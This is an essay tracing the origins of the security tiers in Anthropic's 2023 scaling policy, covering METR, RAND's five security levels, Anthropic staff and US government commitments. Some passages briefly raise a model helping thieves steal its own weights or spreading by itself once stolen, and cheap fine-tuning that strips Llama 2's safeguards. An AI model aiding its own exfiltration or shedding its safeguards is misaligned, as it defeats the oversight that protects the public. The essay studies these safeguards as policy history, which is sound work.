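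He also listed three goals in 2026. The first was to give developers a reason to work urgently on safeguards, because missing a standard they had publicly set themselves would be embarrassing. The second was to try out practices that regulators might later adopt. The third was to build agreement about which AI risks are real and what would reduce them. METR had made corresponding points in its 2023 post, writing that a policy would commit a developer to succeed at its safeguards if it wanted to keep scaling, that voluntary policies would be practice for broader rules, and that people with very different views of the danger could support such policies.

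His claim that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies needs more caution, because he had an obvious interest in remembering the original idea as flexible. When he wrote this, he had worked full-time at Anthropic for about a year, mainly on its scaling policy, and had led a revision that moved away from hard commitments to pause. He was also still married to the company's president.

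The documents from 2023 support him in part. METR suggested an escape clause under which a developer could keep scaling if other developers' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic included a narrower exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

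But METR also included readiness to pause among its five parts. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) counted a higher probability of a pause among the benefits of policies like Anthropic's. Karnofsky said he was reporting only his own thinking, and he may well be right about himself, but Christiano hoped for something a little different.

The evidence for the rule's origin doesn't depend much on Karnofsky's memory, because METR and Anthropic both documented METR's role in September 2023, more than a year before he joined Anthropic. His marriage matters more to the question of how much he and Anthropic's leaders influenced each other in conversation, which can't be settled from documents.

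### By way of the essays, or of the tests?

Christiano, Barnes and Karnofsky all belonged to the community, so there is a strong case for crediting its members with the idea of tying security to capabilities. If Amodei's memory is right, Anthropic's leadership shares that credit. The case for crediting the security essays is much weaker. METR cited research on biological weapons in its post but didn't name any of the essays. Amodei and Christiano reportedly started from unsolved safety problems, with security as one of the measures a threshold might require.

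Even Karnofsky, who wrote about both security and testing, seems to have thought of them as separate projects in 2023. His 80,000 Hours interview that year, *How AI could take over the world*, covers a playbook of several interventions, with information security in a separate chapter from standards and from designing tests.

The people designing tests also didn't need the essays to see that security mattered. Once someone has decided to look for dangerous capabilities, it follows almost immediately that developers have to keep models with those capabilities out of the wrong hands. Shevlane and colleagues drew the same conclusion in a paper that was mostly about other things.

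The essays may have had more effect on how much attention security got. METR made strong information security a requirement in both of its examples, though it could have chosen other safeguards. Christiano wrote that AI developers "do not have the security or internal controls" to safely train very powerful models, which is close to a claim made in the essays since 2019. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that a major goal of if-then commitments was to push companies towards security that could resist even foreign intelligence services. That goal goes back to his earlier writing and to Ladish and Heim's, and someone who cared only about testing might not have had it.

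No public document shows Christiano or Barnes taking the idea from an essay, and they could have picked up the same concern from colleagues. I guess that METR would still have proposed a similar rule without the essays, perhaps with less emphasis on theft. It could not have done so without the work on testing, because there would have been no thresholds to tie security requirements to.

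## Where did the security measures in Anthropic's policy come from?

METR wanted developers to match their security to their models' capabilities, but left them to decide how much security each capability called for and how to achieve it. Anthropic wrote that the lists of practical measures in its security appendix were based on a forthcoming report by Sella Nevo of RAND, Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, and others. It didn't name a source for its choice of which attackers to stop at each level.

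### The tiers in the 2023 policy

The lowest level, ASL-1, is for models that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess, and it requires no security. At ASL-2, where Anthropic placed its models in 2023, the company promised to "harden security against opportunistic attackers". It did not believe that merely possessing one of these models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it would still treat the weights as core intellectual property, in keeping with the White House commitments. A company could write the ASL-2 requirements without sharing any of the community's fears.

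At ASL-3, non-state attackers should be "unlikely to be able to steal model weights", and states should be unable to do so "without significant expense". Here Anthropic was worried that a thief might use a model to cause a catastrophe, since an ASL-3 model could substantially increase the risk of, for example, a biological attack. The company also saw a small risk that later improvements in technique could let a stolen model survive and spread by itself. Because a thief could train away a model's refusals, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 should depend on what a model knows and can do, whether or not it is willing to help. The company thought that the ASL-3 standard would be hard to meet and might apply within a year or two.

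A footnote narrows the promise by defining "non-state attackers" as hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies, excluding about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing. Anthropic would consider those groups, along with states, at higher levels.

Anthropic attached this footnote to its definition of a dangerous capability, where it predicted that AI would first increase the danger from non-state attackers. Presumably a group with a state's resources has less to gain from an ASL-3 model, since it can already hire scientists. Anthropic therefore seems to have chosen which thieves to stop partly by asking whom a stolen model would make more dangerous. Anyone who had already accepted the link between capabilities and security could have reasoned this way without RAND or the security essays.

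ASL-4 was only a sketch, which Anthropic expected to change. Anthropic said stealing a model's weights should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if a significant number of employees and the model itself were helping them. This would require better security than the strongest technology companies had at the time. Anthropic might have to build secure rooms like those where US intelligence agencies handle secrets, and it expected to need new research and several years of planning. It also wanted outside auditors to check the security. Under one suggested threshold, a model might count as ASL-4 if its weights, once stolen, would give a massive boost to a malicious AI programme.

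In 2022, Ladish and Heim asked for security as strong as that of national governments. Only the ASL-4 sketch in Anthropic's 2023 policy comes close, and Anthropic did not commit to it.

### How RAND built its five levels

RAND published an interim report in autumn 2023 and the final one in 2024. The researchers studied only the theft or copying of a frontier model's weights, for two reasons. The weights combine everything that is expensive about a model, including computing power, data and technical know-how. They are also easier to guard than most secrets because the file is enormous and few people need to read all of it, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's basic design.

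The team worked in four steps:

1. They sorted attackers into five categories by skill, time, money and existing access.
2. They listed the routes an attacker could take to the weights. A route qualified if someone had demonstrably used it in the real world, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.
3. They asked experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed by each route against an ordinary technology company. Scores ran from 1 (at most a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%).
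4. They assigned defences to levels. As a starting point, a defence against a particular route went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. The team then adjusted the levels with the experts.

Bribing an employee, for example, scores 1 for amateurs and opportunists but 4 for the category that includes crime syndicates, so a programme to detect disloyal insiders first appears at SL3. Pressuring a company through people with power over it scores 1 for those three categories and 3 for the leading state hackers, and investor vetting first appears at SL4.

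The scores are less precise than they look. Few experts commented on every route, and some gave ranges or only comments instead of a single score, so the team looked for the centre of the group's opinion rather than calculating an average. It also held workshops where experts could debate the scores in person.

According to VentureBeat, the interim report contained 40 routes. The final report has 38, in nine groups that range from exploiting software flaws to recruiting insiders. Its tables list roughly 165 defensive measures: about 25 at SL1, about 40 at each of the next three levels, and 17 at SL5. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

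The budgets in this table are RAND's upper limits for a single operation, and the last column gives the nearest tier in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | ASL-2 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | ASL-3 |
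| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | ASL-4 sketch, in part |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | ASL-4 sketch |

ASL-3 goes beyond SL3 by requiring that theft be expensive for a state, but Anthropic didn't define "significant expense". RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 operations a year costing $10 million each. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so a state that stole a similar model for $10 million would have spent about an eighth of the training cost. RAND also warns against judging a state's costs by the full price of developing an attack, because a state that already has the tools can reuse them for much less. ASL-3 might therefore deter a state much less than its wording suggests.

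### Whose list was it?

Anthropic's lists also share wording with RAND's. For ASL-2, Anthropic called for "mandatory external reviews" and "integrated security approaches", and RAND uses both phrases at SL2. For ASL-3, Anthropic promised three measures that are also in RAND's SL3: limiting how many times a model will run for each set of credentials, avoiding interactions with the model that bypass monitoring, and setting up effective "honeypots" (decoys that reveal an intruder).

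Any competent security team might have proposed any one of these measures, but two teams working separately would be much less likely to divide so many of them between the same two levels and describe them so similarly. Anthropic wrote that it was summarising RAND's work, which suggests that RAND's team had already sorted many of the measures by September 2023. RAND could in principle have copied from Anthropic, since RAND's final report came out after Anthropic's policy.

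Some of Anthropic's commitments must have come from elsewhere. The company included a programme to detect insider threats at ASL-2, whereas RAND excludes insiders from the attackers SL2 should stop. The White House commitments are the likelier source for this programme, since Anthropic described its ASL-2 list as covering everything in them and more.

Compartmentalisation is another exception. At ASL-3, Anthropic promised to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to the people who needed it, so that others couldn't use them to build dangerous models. RAND's study covered only weights. Anthropic had also taken some first steps towards this by the time it published the policy, so the company's own staff are a more plausible source.

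The origin of the attacker ranking is less clear. In its acknowledgement, Anthropic says it developed the measures "in consultation with" the RAND team, but it doesn't mention the definitions of the tiers. In 2024 RAND wrote that companies often defined their levels by which attackers a model needed protection from, and that its own levels "align with existing voluntary policies", citing Anthropic's as one example. This suggests that RAND fitted its levels at least partly to the companies' tiers.

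Anthropic's footnote lists hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial espionage, in that order. RAND's description of SL3 attackers lists the same three in the same order, with disgruntled employees added before industrial espionage. Probably the two teams worked out the ranking together during 2023, or one gave the other an early version. The published documents don't show who proposed it.

Neither team could have copied the ranking from the best-known general guidance. RAND notes that general security frameworks had been moving away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, which suits a company that mainly risks its own money. RAND wanted fixed levels because a theft from an AI developer could harm many other people, so governments and the public need to know what a company's security can withstand. The idea wasn't new to the security profession,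 since some standards for narrower kinds of equipment did have levels.

### Was RAND a channel for the community?

If the measures came from RAND, the community could still have influenced them through RAND's people, donors or sources.

The personal links are strong, beginning with the two researchers who reportedly had close ties to effective altruism. One of them, Sella Nevo, directs RAND's Meselson Center, which works on reducing the risk of large-scale catastrophes from biology and new technology. He told VentureBeat in 2023 that it was "eminently plausible" that AI models would have significant national security importance within two years, and that the industry was not on track to protect them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said he was most concerned about someone using a stolen model to do something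 terrible. The earliest essay had given at least as much attention to theft worsening the race between developers, so Nevo shared the community's concern with catastrophe but focused on a somewhat different one.

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, is the most direct link between RAND and Anthropic. He co-authored the interim report, which was the research behind the policy's security measures, and was one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Paul Christiano, who had designed the framework that tied security to capabilities, was also one of the five trustees when Anthropic published its policy.

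Matheny could easily have put Nevo's team in touch with Anthropic or encouraged the company to take the work seriously. His position doesn't show that he did either, and Anthropic's security staff had their own reasons to talk to people who were studying their main problem. Anthropic credits the report's authors as a group and names only Nevo and Lahav.

The funding is weaker evidence of a link, because RAND says only that "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for the work and doesn't name the donors. Open Philanthropy is an obvious candidate, since it gave RAND large grants for work on emerging technology in 2023. But even if Open Philanthropy did pay, a funder can choose the subject of a study without influencing which defences the researchers recommend.

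RAND's reference list doesn't include Ladish and Heim's essay, Karnofsky's posts or the DasSarma interview. This is weak evidence that they had little influence on the report, though slightly stronger than a missing citation usually is, because RAND cites many blog posts by security companies and individual researchers. The team wanted evidence that particular attacks had worked, and the essays contained little.

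RAND thanks two of the essayists, Heim and Karnofsky, among others, for editing, reviewing or strategic thinking. They could have affected the study's scope or how the team explained its importance. They probably weren't the main source of its technical content, because RAND lists them separately from the experts it thanks for insights and contributions to the report's ideas.

The experts came from several worlds:

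| Group | Number interviewed |
|---|---|
| Senior security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Government specialists in national security | 6 |
| Prominent figures in the security industry | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations | 4 |
| Specialists in insider threats | 2 |

More than half of the 32 had worked at a frontier AI organisation. Besides Anthropic's Jason Clinton, RAND thanks Jade Leung, who had moved to OpenAI by the time she co-wrote the 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks. So the companies helped create the advice they later received. When Anthropic adopted a measure from RAND's list, it may have been following a suggestion that its own security chief had made and other experts had checked.

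There is a good case that RAND would have arrived at much the same measures without the community. It had its own security expertise, and in 2017, two years before the first of the security essays, it published a study of software flaws that attackers know about but defenders don't. Its later study of model-weight security drew on government security frameworks and on catalogues of attack methods that security professionals already used. The advisers on that study included Chris Inglis, who had been the first US national cyber director, and Phil Venables, then head of security at Google Cloud. Irregular, an AI security company, names Lahav as its chief executive in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its summary of the study.

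The pattern of agreement among the experts supports this case. They largely agreed on what belonged at SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and seriously disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Anthropic's 2023 commitments correspond to SL2 and SL3, and other competent advisers would probably have produced a similar list. The community's beliefs would have made more difference at higher security levels, because they affect whether a private company should try to keep out the world's best spies at all. RAND notes that discussions of commercial security often leave out such attackers. Ladish and Heim had insisted on including them, but government specialists would have considered foreign intelligence services without their essay.

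The community's most likely contribution through RAND was therefore to help start the study and have it cover security needs as far ahead as SL5. The community probably had much less effect on the measures Anthropic promised to adopt.

### What happened to the tiers

Anthropic substantially revised its policy in October 2024. It first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. That was twenty months after the first policy took effect, within the year or two the company had predicted.

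Shortly before the activation, Anthropic changed the policy again so that ASL-3 no longer covered the most sophisticated insiders or those working for a state. This moved ASL-3 further from SL3, the RAND level it most resembled. RAND describes reducing insider risk as a key goal of SL3, partly because the same defences work against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account.

Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris why insiders are hard to guard against. If a chief executive lets 50 people read the weights and is 98% sure that each of them wouldn't steal them, the chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance that at least one would steal them. The calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others', and a 2% chance of theft per person may be too high, but it shows why a company can't rely on hiring trustworthy people.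 Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic.

RAND's work helped Anthropic make the promises in its 2023 policy more specific. The policy required Anthropic to pause whenever its security fell behind its models, which assumes that the company can catch up by working hard enough. But RAND concluded that achieving SL5, the highest security level, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A company that promised to wait for SL5 could be waiting indefinitely, however much it spent. In version 3.0 of its policy, the February 2026 revision that moved away from hard commitments to pause, Anthropic cited this finding to help explain why some promises were unrealistic.

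Holden Karnofsky, who led that revision, judged in 2026 that the policy's effect on Anthropic's security had been mixed. He also accepted blame for having stressed protecting weights. His testimony is useful because people rarely volunteer for blame, and by 2026 he could see the company's security from the inside. But in accepting blame he also claimed influence, which he may have overestimated. DasSarma was describing the weights as the thing to protect at Anthropic in March 2022, before either of the Karnofsky posts that named them. The White House commitments also singled them out, and RAND had its own reasons for starting with them.

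Even if a company protects its weights, a rival who learns how it trains its models may be able to build similar ones. RAND addressed this problem in 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that some of it can leak through a brief chat or a glimpse of a screen. Anthropic had recognised the danger in 2023, when it promised to compartmentalise its training techniques. It had much less guidance to draw on than it did for protecting weights, because RAND's detailed advice on research secrets came almost three years later.

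## What part did Anthropic's own security staff play?

Anthropic's security staff and the security essays are hard to treat as rival explanations for the company's scaling policy, because some of the staff produced the essays. Jeffrey Ladish was on the company's security team when he and Lennart Heim published theirs in May 2022. Nova DasSarma was responsible for security there when she recorded her podcast interview in March 2022. If people like them shaped the policy, the essays might have contributed to it, or might only reflect what Anthropic's staff already thought.

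### Two part-timers and a systems architect

Ladish had been an engineer at Concur Technologies, led security for a cryptocurrency company and started a consultancy. He had also spent a couple of years studying catastrophic risks from nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Ladish and Heim wrote in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that they were not speaking for their employers. But they thanked Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's co-founders, for his feedback, so at least one founder knew the argument before it was published.

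In his 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that he and Mann were Anthropic's only security staff, both part-time, when he wrote the essay. He was also trying to get more people to work on AI security. He remembered being nervous and thinking, "we are so not on track for this".

Ladish's count doesn't fit easily with the 80,000 Hours interview, in which Rob Wiblin introduced DasSarma as responsible for Anthropic's information and computer security. Perhaps Ladish counted only people with a security job. DasSarma was lead systems architect and described her role as more on the infrastructure side, though she thought infrastructure and security "run hand in hand". On either account, the people doing security work did it part-time.

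DasSarma had already loosely linked security to capabilities, saying that protecting code and weights becomes more important as models become more powerful. She also described the guarded rooms where the US military develops secret software and where no outside devices are allowed, and said that some systems seemed to be heading that way. About eighteen months later, Anthropic included rooms of this kind in its sketch of ASL-4. Such rooms are well known to security engineers, so the match is only slight evidence that her thinking influenced the policy.

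Ladish left Anthropic in 2022, at least eight months before the policy took effect, so he wasn't on staff for the final drafting. He may still have left ideas behind or passed them on through people he knew. By early 2024 he had talked to the RAND study team and said they had influenced his thinking a lot.

Ladish's later research also resembles part of the policy. In summer 2023 he and his colleagues showed that a few hundred dollars of extra training could remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model, and Anthropic's reasoning about ASL-3 assumes that a thief could do the same to a stolen model. But Anthropic probably didn't need his result to assume this. Ladish said in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* that most people had already expected it, although he thought nobody had tested it.

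### A security chief from Google

Jason Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023, five months before the policy took effect. He was the company's first chief information security officer, according to Databricks' speaker biography, *Jason Clinton*. In his last role at Google, he led infrastructure security for the Chrome browser. His team there worked on defence against insiders and against "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled and well-funded attackers, often states, that try to stay inside a network unnoticed.

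Clinton was also part of the community before he joined Anthropic. He gave money to charity each year and had taught a training session for a Facebook group on information security in effective altruism, apparently the one Zabel and Muehlhauser advertised at the top of their 2019 essay.

In March 2023, while still at Google, Clinton invited people who considered themselves aligned with effective altruism to a book club on security engineering. He offered it as a remedy for the community's shortage of security skills, the problem the 2019 essay had described. The club was to meet every two weeks for about five months from 1 April. It followed the first stage of an eighteen-month programme he had used to train Google software engineers as security engineers. Wiblin later recommended the club to his listeners, and Ladish praised it in his talk.

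Clinton had not been easy for the community's organisations to recruit, though. Before he left Google, he had argued publicly that a highly paid engineer had good reasons to stay at a large technology company and donate. He guessed that an early effective altruist start-up had about a 20% chance of surviving for five years and being effective. He also estimated that an engineer who left for one and returned two years later, after it failed, would lose around $2 million in lifetime earnings. Anthropic was much larger than the start-ups he had in mind, so he could have joined it without changing his view.

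Ladish believed, from outside the company, that Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people under Clinton by February 2024 and would soon double. The Stack reported that Anthropic later hired Vitaly Gudanets, formerly of Netflix, as its security chief and kept Clinton as his deputy.

### What Anthropic recommended in July 2023

Anthropic published its own security advice, *Frontier Model Security*, on 25 July 2023, about three months after Clinton arrived and four days after the White House commitments. The short post is addressed to other developers and to governments, and its main recommendation is "two-party control".

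Under two-party control, nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive systems. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic compared this to a vault that opens only when two people use their keys. It wanted the rule to cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying a frontier model. Major technology companies already used the method to defend against the most advanced attackers and disloyal employees, and Anthropic thought small AI developers could too.

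The other technical recommendation was to follow two existing standards for secure software development. Anthropic argued that the standards would largely apply to AI models because producing a model is almost identical to building software. Together, the standards would create a chain of custody, so people could trace a deployed model back to the company that made it.

Anthropic didn't name the post's author, but the post fits Clinton's background better than the company's public statements of 2022. Ladish, Heim and DasSarma hadn't recommended two-party control. When Wiblin described a vault for some of the internet's most important keys, which six of nine keyholders had to open together, DasSarma replied that this would be harder with many other kinds of asset. The nearest suggestion in the debate around the essays came from the LessWrong commenter who had worked at two of the largest technology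 companies and wanted several people to approve every change to an AI developer's systems.

Two-party control probably came to Anthropic from large technology companies, and Clinton is the obvious person to have brought it. It could also have come through Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who co-wrote the May 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks, which included a similar rule.

The post resembles the essays more in its ambition than in its measures. Anthropic wrote that frontier models need security "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies", and Ladish and Heim had also wanted an extraordinary effort. But they had argued mainly from the risk of human extinction, whereas Anthropic wrote about economic and national security. The company may have chosen that argument to suit the governments it was asking to treat AI more like critical infrastructure, so the post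 doesn't show whether its writers shared the community's fear of extinction.

### From the post to the policy

Eight weeks later, Anthropic listed the security measures for ASL-3 on the last page of its scaling policy and linked to the July post there.

| Subject | July post | September policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party control | Recommended for all systems that build or run frontier models | Part of the ASL-3 programme against insider threats, under the name "multi-party controls" |
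| Secure development standards | Recommended | Part of ASL-3 |
| Research secrets | Need protection, by unspecified means | Only people who need to know about training techniques have access to them at ASL-3 |
| Attackers | Mentions well-resourced attackers but doesn't rank them | Defines each level by the attackers it should stop |
| More capable models | Will need stronger protection | Need a specified level of protection once they cross a threshold |
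| Security that falls behind | Not covered | Anthropic pauses training |

In July, Anthropic said it was already implementing two-party control and both development standards. In September, it made them requirements for the next generation of models. So the company seems to have based ASL-3 partly on what its security team was already building. This is the best evidence that the staff influenced the policy's contents.

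The evidence isn't conclusive, because RAND's team may have recommended the same controls, possibly at Clinton's suggestion.

The July post also makes it more likely that compartmentalisation came from Anthropic's own staff, because the company already said in it that developers must protect the research used to build their models.

The post is much weaker evidence about the lower half of the table, which covers the thresholds, the ranking of attackers and the rule about pausing. Anthropic's security staff may have had little to do with these. But the company had been drafting its policy for some time, and it may have decided not to reveal the most important parts early.

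### Did the essays shape the staff, or the staff the essays?

Good evidence that the essays persuaded Anthropic's security staff would be someone who joined after reading one, or who said it had changed their mind. Ladish had certainly read the 2019 essay, since he and Heim presented theirs as a follow-up. But his training and interest in catastrophe could have led him to the same conclusions without it, and he didn't say in his essay or his talk that the 2019 essay had brought him to Anthropic.

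Clinton is a more interesting case because he joined eleven months after Ladish and Heim's essay and had been active in the groups where such essays circulated. The dates fit the community having recruited him, but they don't show that an essay did, and he could have heard about the job from a friend. His knowledge of security came from Google, so if the community influenced him, it probably affected where he worked rather than what he knew.

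There is much better evidence that the staff used the essays and interviews to recruit. Ladish and Heim wrote "we're hiring!" beside the name of Ladish's employer. DasSarma told listeners that anyone in security who wanted an interesting problem could almost certainly find a role at Anthropic.

Besides seeking applicants, both texts discuss the Pegasus attack on iPhones and the recent theft of data from the chip designer Nvidia, and both express concern about AI-written code. DasSarma worried that the usual environment for testing such code didn't isolate it well enough. Ladish and Heim warned that a Docker container, a common way of separating a program from the rest of a computer, might not be enough to hold a model with unknown abilities. Perhaps they had discussed these things at work, although both attacks were also well known to anyone following security news.

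DasSarma thought Nvidia probably couldn't have prevented the theft, while Ladish and Heim thought good security could have limited it or made it much more expensive. This disagreement makes it more likely that each was giving a personal opinion rather than repeating a company line.

The essays could still have influenced the policy through recruits. But when Ladish described the team's growth in his 2024 talk, he didn't name anyone who had joined Anthropic because of his essay.

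Anthropic's founders may also have been concerned about theft before the security essays appeared. The clearest sign would be a founder discussing the problem or working on it before then. Several of the founders had come from OpenAI, which initially withheld the weights of its GPT-2 model in February 2019, four months before the first essay. OpenAI was worried about misuse by the public rather than theft, but anyone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has an obvious reason to stop people from stealing it.

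The best evidence about Anthropic itself is that Mann, a co-founder, spent part of his time on security when the company had almost nobody else to do it. He presumably thought it mattered. He was already doing this work when the 2022 essay appeared, so that essay can't have first interested him in security. The 2019 essay could have, but the concern was older than that.

Other public statements from the founders came later. The paper that Clark co-wrote, which called for stronger security, appeared in May 2023. That July, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) cited chief executive Dario Amodei's testimony to the US Senate on models that might gain abilities relevant to national security. Such abilities would be a reason to guard the weights, but Anthropic cited the testimony to explain why it tested its models. The founders had therefore publicly raised both the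 risk and the need for stronger security before the policy appeared, but these statements came too late to show where the concern began.

In *Security controls including securing model weights*, written for the UK government, Anthropic later called itself "a consistent advocate" of stronger security at AI developers. For details it referred readers to a blog post, evidently the one from July 2023. Mann's work and the 2022 texts are better evidence of early concern than this later self-description.

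Most plausibly, Anthropic's founders and early staff already shared the community's worry about theft, and Ladish and DasSarma then helped to spread it. The essays may have made hiring easier, but they probably did little to persuade Anthropic that it had a problem.

### Who wrote the security requirements?

Anthropic named some outside advisers in its 2023 policy but none of the employees who wrote it, so readers can't tell from the document who drafted the security requirements or decided what belonged at each level.

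Clinton is the most likely person to have led the work on the technical lists, given his job and the lists' overlap with the July post. His biographies offer limited evidence of this. OASIS (2025), a standards organisation whose board he was a candidate for, described him as promoting the security team's work to "uphold" the scaling policy, which he could do without having written any of it.

The policy also gave the main responsibility for carrying out its commitments to a new Responsible Scaling Officer, who would report to the board every quarter and point out any failures. The security chief's named role was to join the emergency discussion if a model had already passed a threshold. This suggests that Anthropic saw the policy as a matter for the whole company, with security as one part.

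Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, is another insider who has spoken publicly about the policy, in an interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished as *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with Nick Joseph, from the 80,000 Hours Podcast*. The interview covered, among other things, whether the present state of security makes it impossible to train AGI responsibly. Because Joseph ran the work that a pause would interrupt, he was better placed to describe how the requirements affect training than to say who worded the security lists.

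Security staff have good reasons to say little. In a 2023 conversation that 80,000 Hours later reprinted, Wiblin said that he had been trying to get security people from AI companies onto his podcast, but that they only wanted to divulge so much. The lack of a detailed account from Clinton's team is therefore only weak evidence that the team played a small part.

The policy's wording doesn't identify its drafters either. The ASL-3 promise to make theft expensive for states resembles an argument Karnofsky made to Wiblin in 2023. He said better security would be worthwhile even if a state could still steal a model, because the theft would cost more money, carry more risk and take longer, and the developer might build a better system in the meantime. Ladish and Heim had also written about making attacks more expensive. But security professionals commonly consider how expensive an attack would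 be, and Clinton would have known the idea from his work at Google.

In 2024, Ladish himself thought that companies' existing incentives might be enough to reach SL3, and perhaps SL4 for some, but not SL5. Anthropic's firm commitments in 2023 went only about as far as SL3, so his estimate is another reason not to overstate the community's role in these requirements.

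## How much did governments shape the security commitments?

While Anthropic was drafting its policy, American and British officials were asking it and its competitors for promises about safety and security. Anthropic cited both its promises to the White House and emerging government proposals in the policy, so governments clearly had some influence. It is less clear which parts of the policy they affected.

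### The promise to the White House

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Each company promised to treat these weights as core intellectual property, which included:

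- limiting access to people whose jobs require it;
- setting up a robust programme to detect insider threats;
- storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment.

The insider programme had to be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". This standard depends on each company's existing practice, so a company that guarded its trade secrets badly could guard its weights just as badly and still keep its promise. Anthropic's tiers are instead based on the attackers that security must withstand, so weak security fails even if it is normal for the company.

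The promise was also narrow. It applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others already released, and it carried no penalties. It also didn't stop companies from choosing to give their weights away. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, observed that the companies had agreed to release weights only when they intended to, but hadn't agreed on how to decide. Meta could therefore sign and continue to let people download some of its most advanced models.

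Anthropic repeated all three measures almost word for word at ASL-2 and called its ASL-2 security themes "a superset" of the July commitments. It also applied the measures to Claude 2, which the July commitments didn't cover, and added many others from RAND's work, such as regular supplier reviews and records of office visitors.

The White House commitments therefore explain the wording of three ASL-2 measures, but they may not explain why Anthropic was taking them. Nova DasSarma, who worked there at the time, had recommended limiting access to weights in her podcast interview, released thirteen months before the commitments. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news report on the commitments, suggested that the companies might already be following most of them. That would be unsurprising, since companies asked for voluntary promises will mostly make the ones they don't mind making.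 But a public promise makes it harder for a company to drop a measure that later becomes inconvenient.

OpenAI also connected its Preparedness Framework to the July commitments. In an October update on how it was carrying them out, OpenAI (2023) announced that it was developing the framework and repeated the White House's phrase "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". The update shows how OpenAI wanted governments to see the framework. It is weaker evidence of why the company decided to write it, because a company reporting on its promises has a reason to count everything it is doing towards them.

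### Tests and security, but no link between them

The July commitments include the two main parts of a scaling policy. In the first commitment, the companies promised to test whether their models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether the models could copy themselves. Anthropic later used similar capabilities to define ASL-3. In the third commitment, the companies promised to protect their model weights.

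But the companies didn't promise to strengthen their security if the tests found something dangerous, or to pause if they couldn't. Every model the commitments covered would get the same protection. Ee and O'Brien noticed a similar gap in the release rules, since the companies hadn't explained how their test results would affect the decision to release a model.

Eight more companies made the commitments on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), bringing the total to fifteen a week before Anthropic published its policy. If the commitments had been enough to make companies adopt thresholds and tiers, several of the fifteen should have done so fairly soon, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had by the end of the year. Both had also let ARC Evals test their models before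 release, which seems more likely to explain the difference, although two companies are a small sample.

### Spies had their own reasons to worry

American intelligence officials had warned companies about the theft of AI before the July commitments. In spring 2023, General Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), testified to Congress that his agency had stressed to several US companies how important it was to secure their intellectual property. He said AI "will be a target of our adversaries". Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* (2023) took "adversaries" to mean mainly China.

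The White House took up security soon afterwards. Anne Neuberger, its chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies at a security conference in late April. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the leaders of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the three main subjects was protecting AI systems from malicious actors and attacks. But FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting* describes Neuberger asking for labels on AI-generated content, openness about training data and more sharing of good practice, and doesn't mention weights. The best evidence that officials discussed theft with the companies is Nakasone's testimony and a remark by Neuberger, reported by Ee and O'Brien, that the government had already given leading AI developers cybersecurity briefings.

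An NSA study also identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. The Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported that Nakasone announced a new AI security centre on 28 September, after the study. The announcement came nine days after Anthropic's policy, so it could not have influenced it, but the agency had been concerned for at least six months by then.

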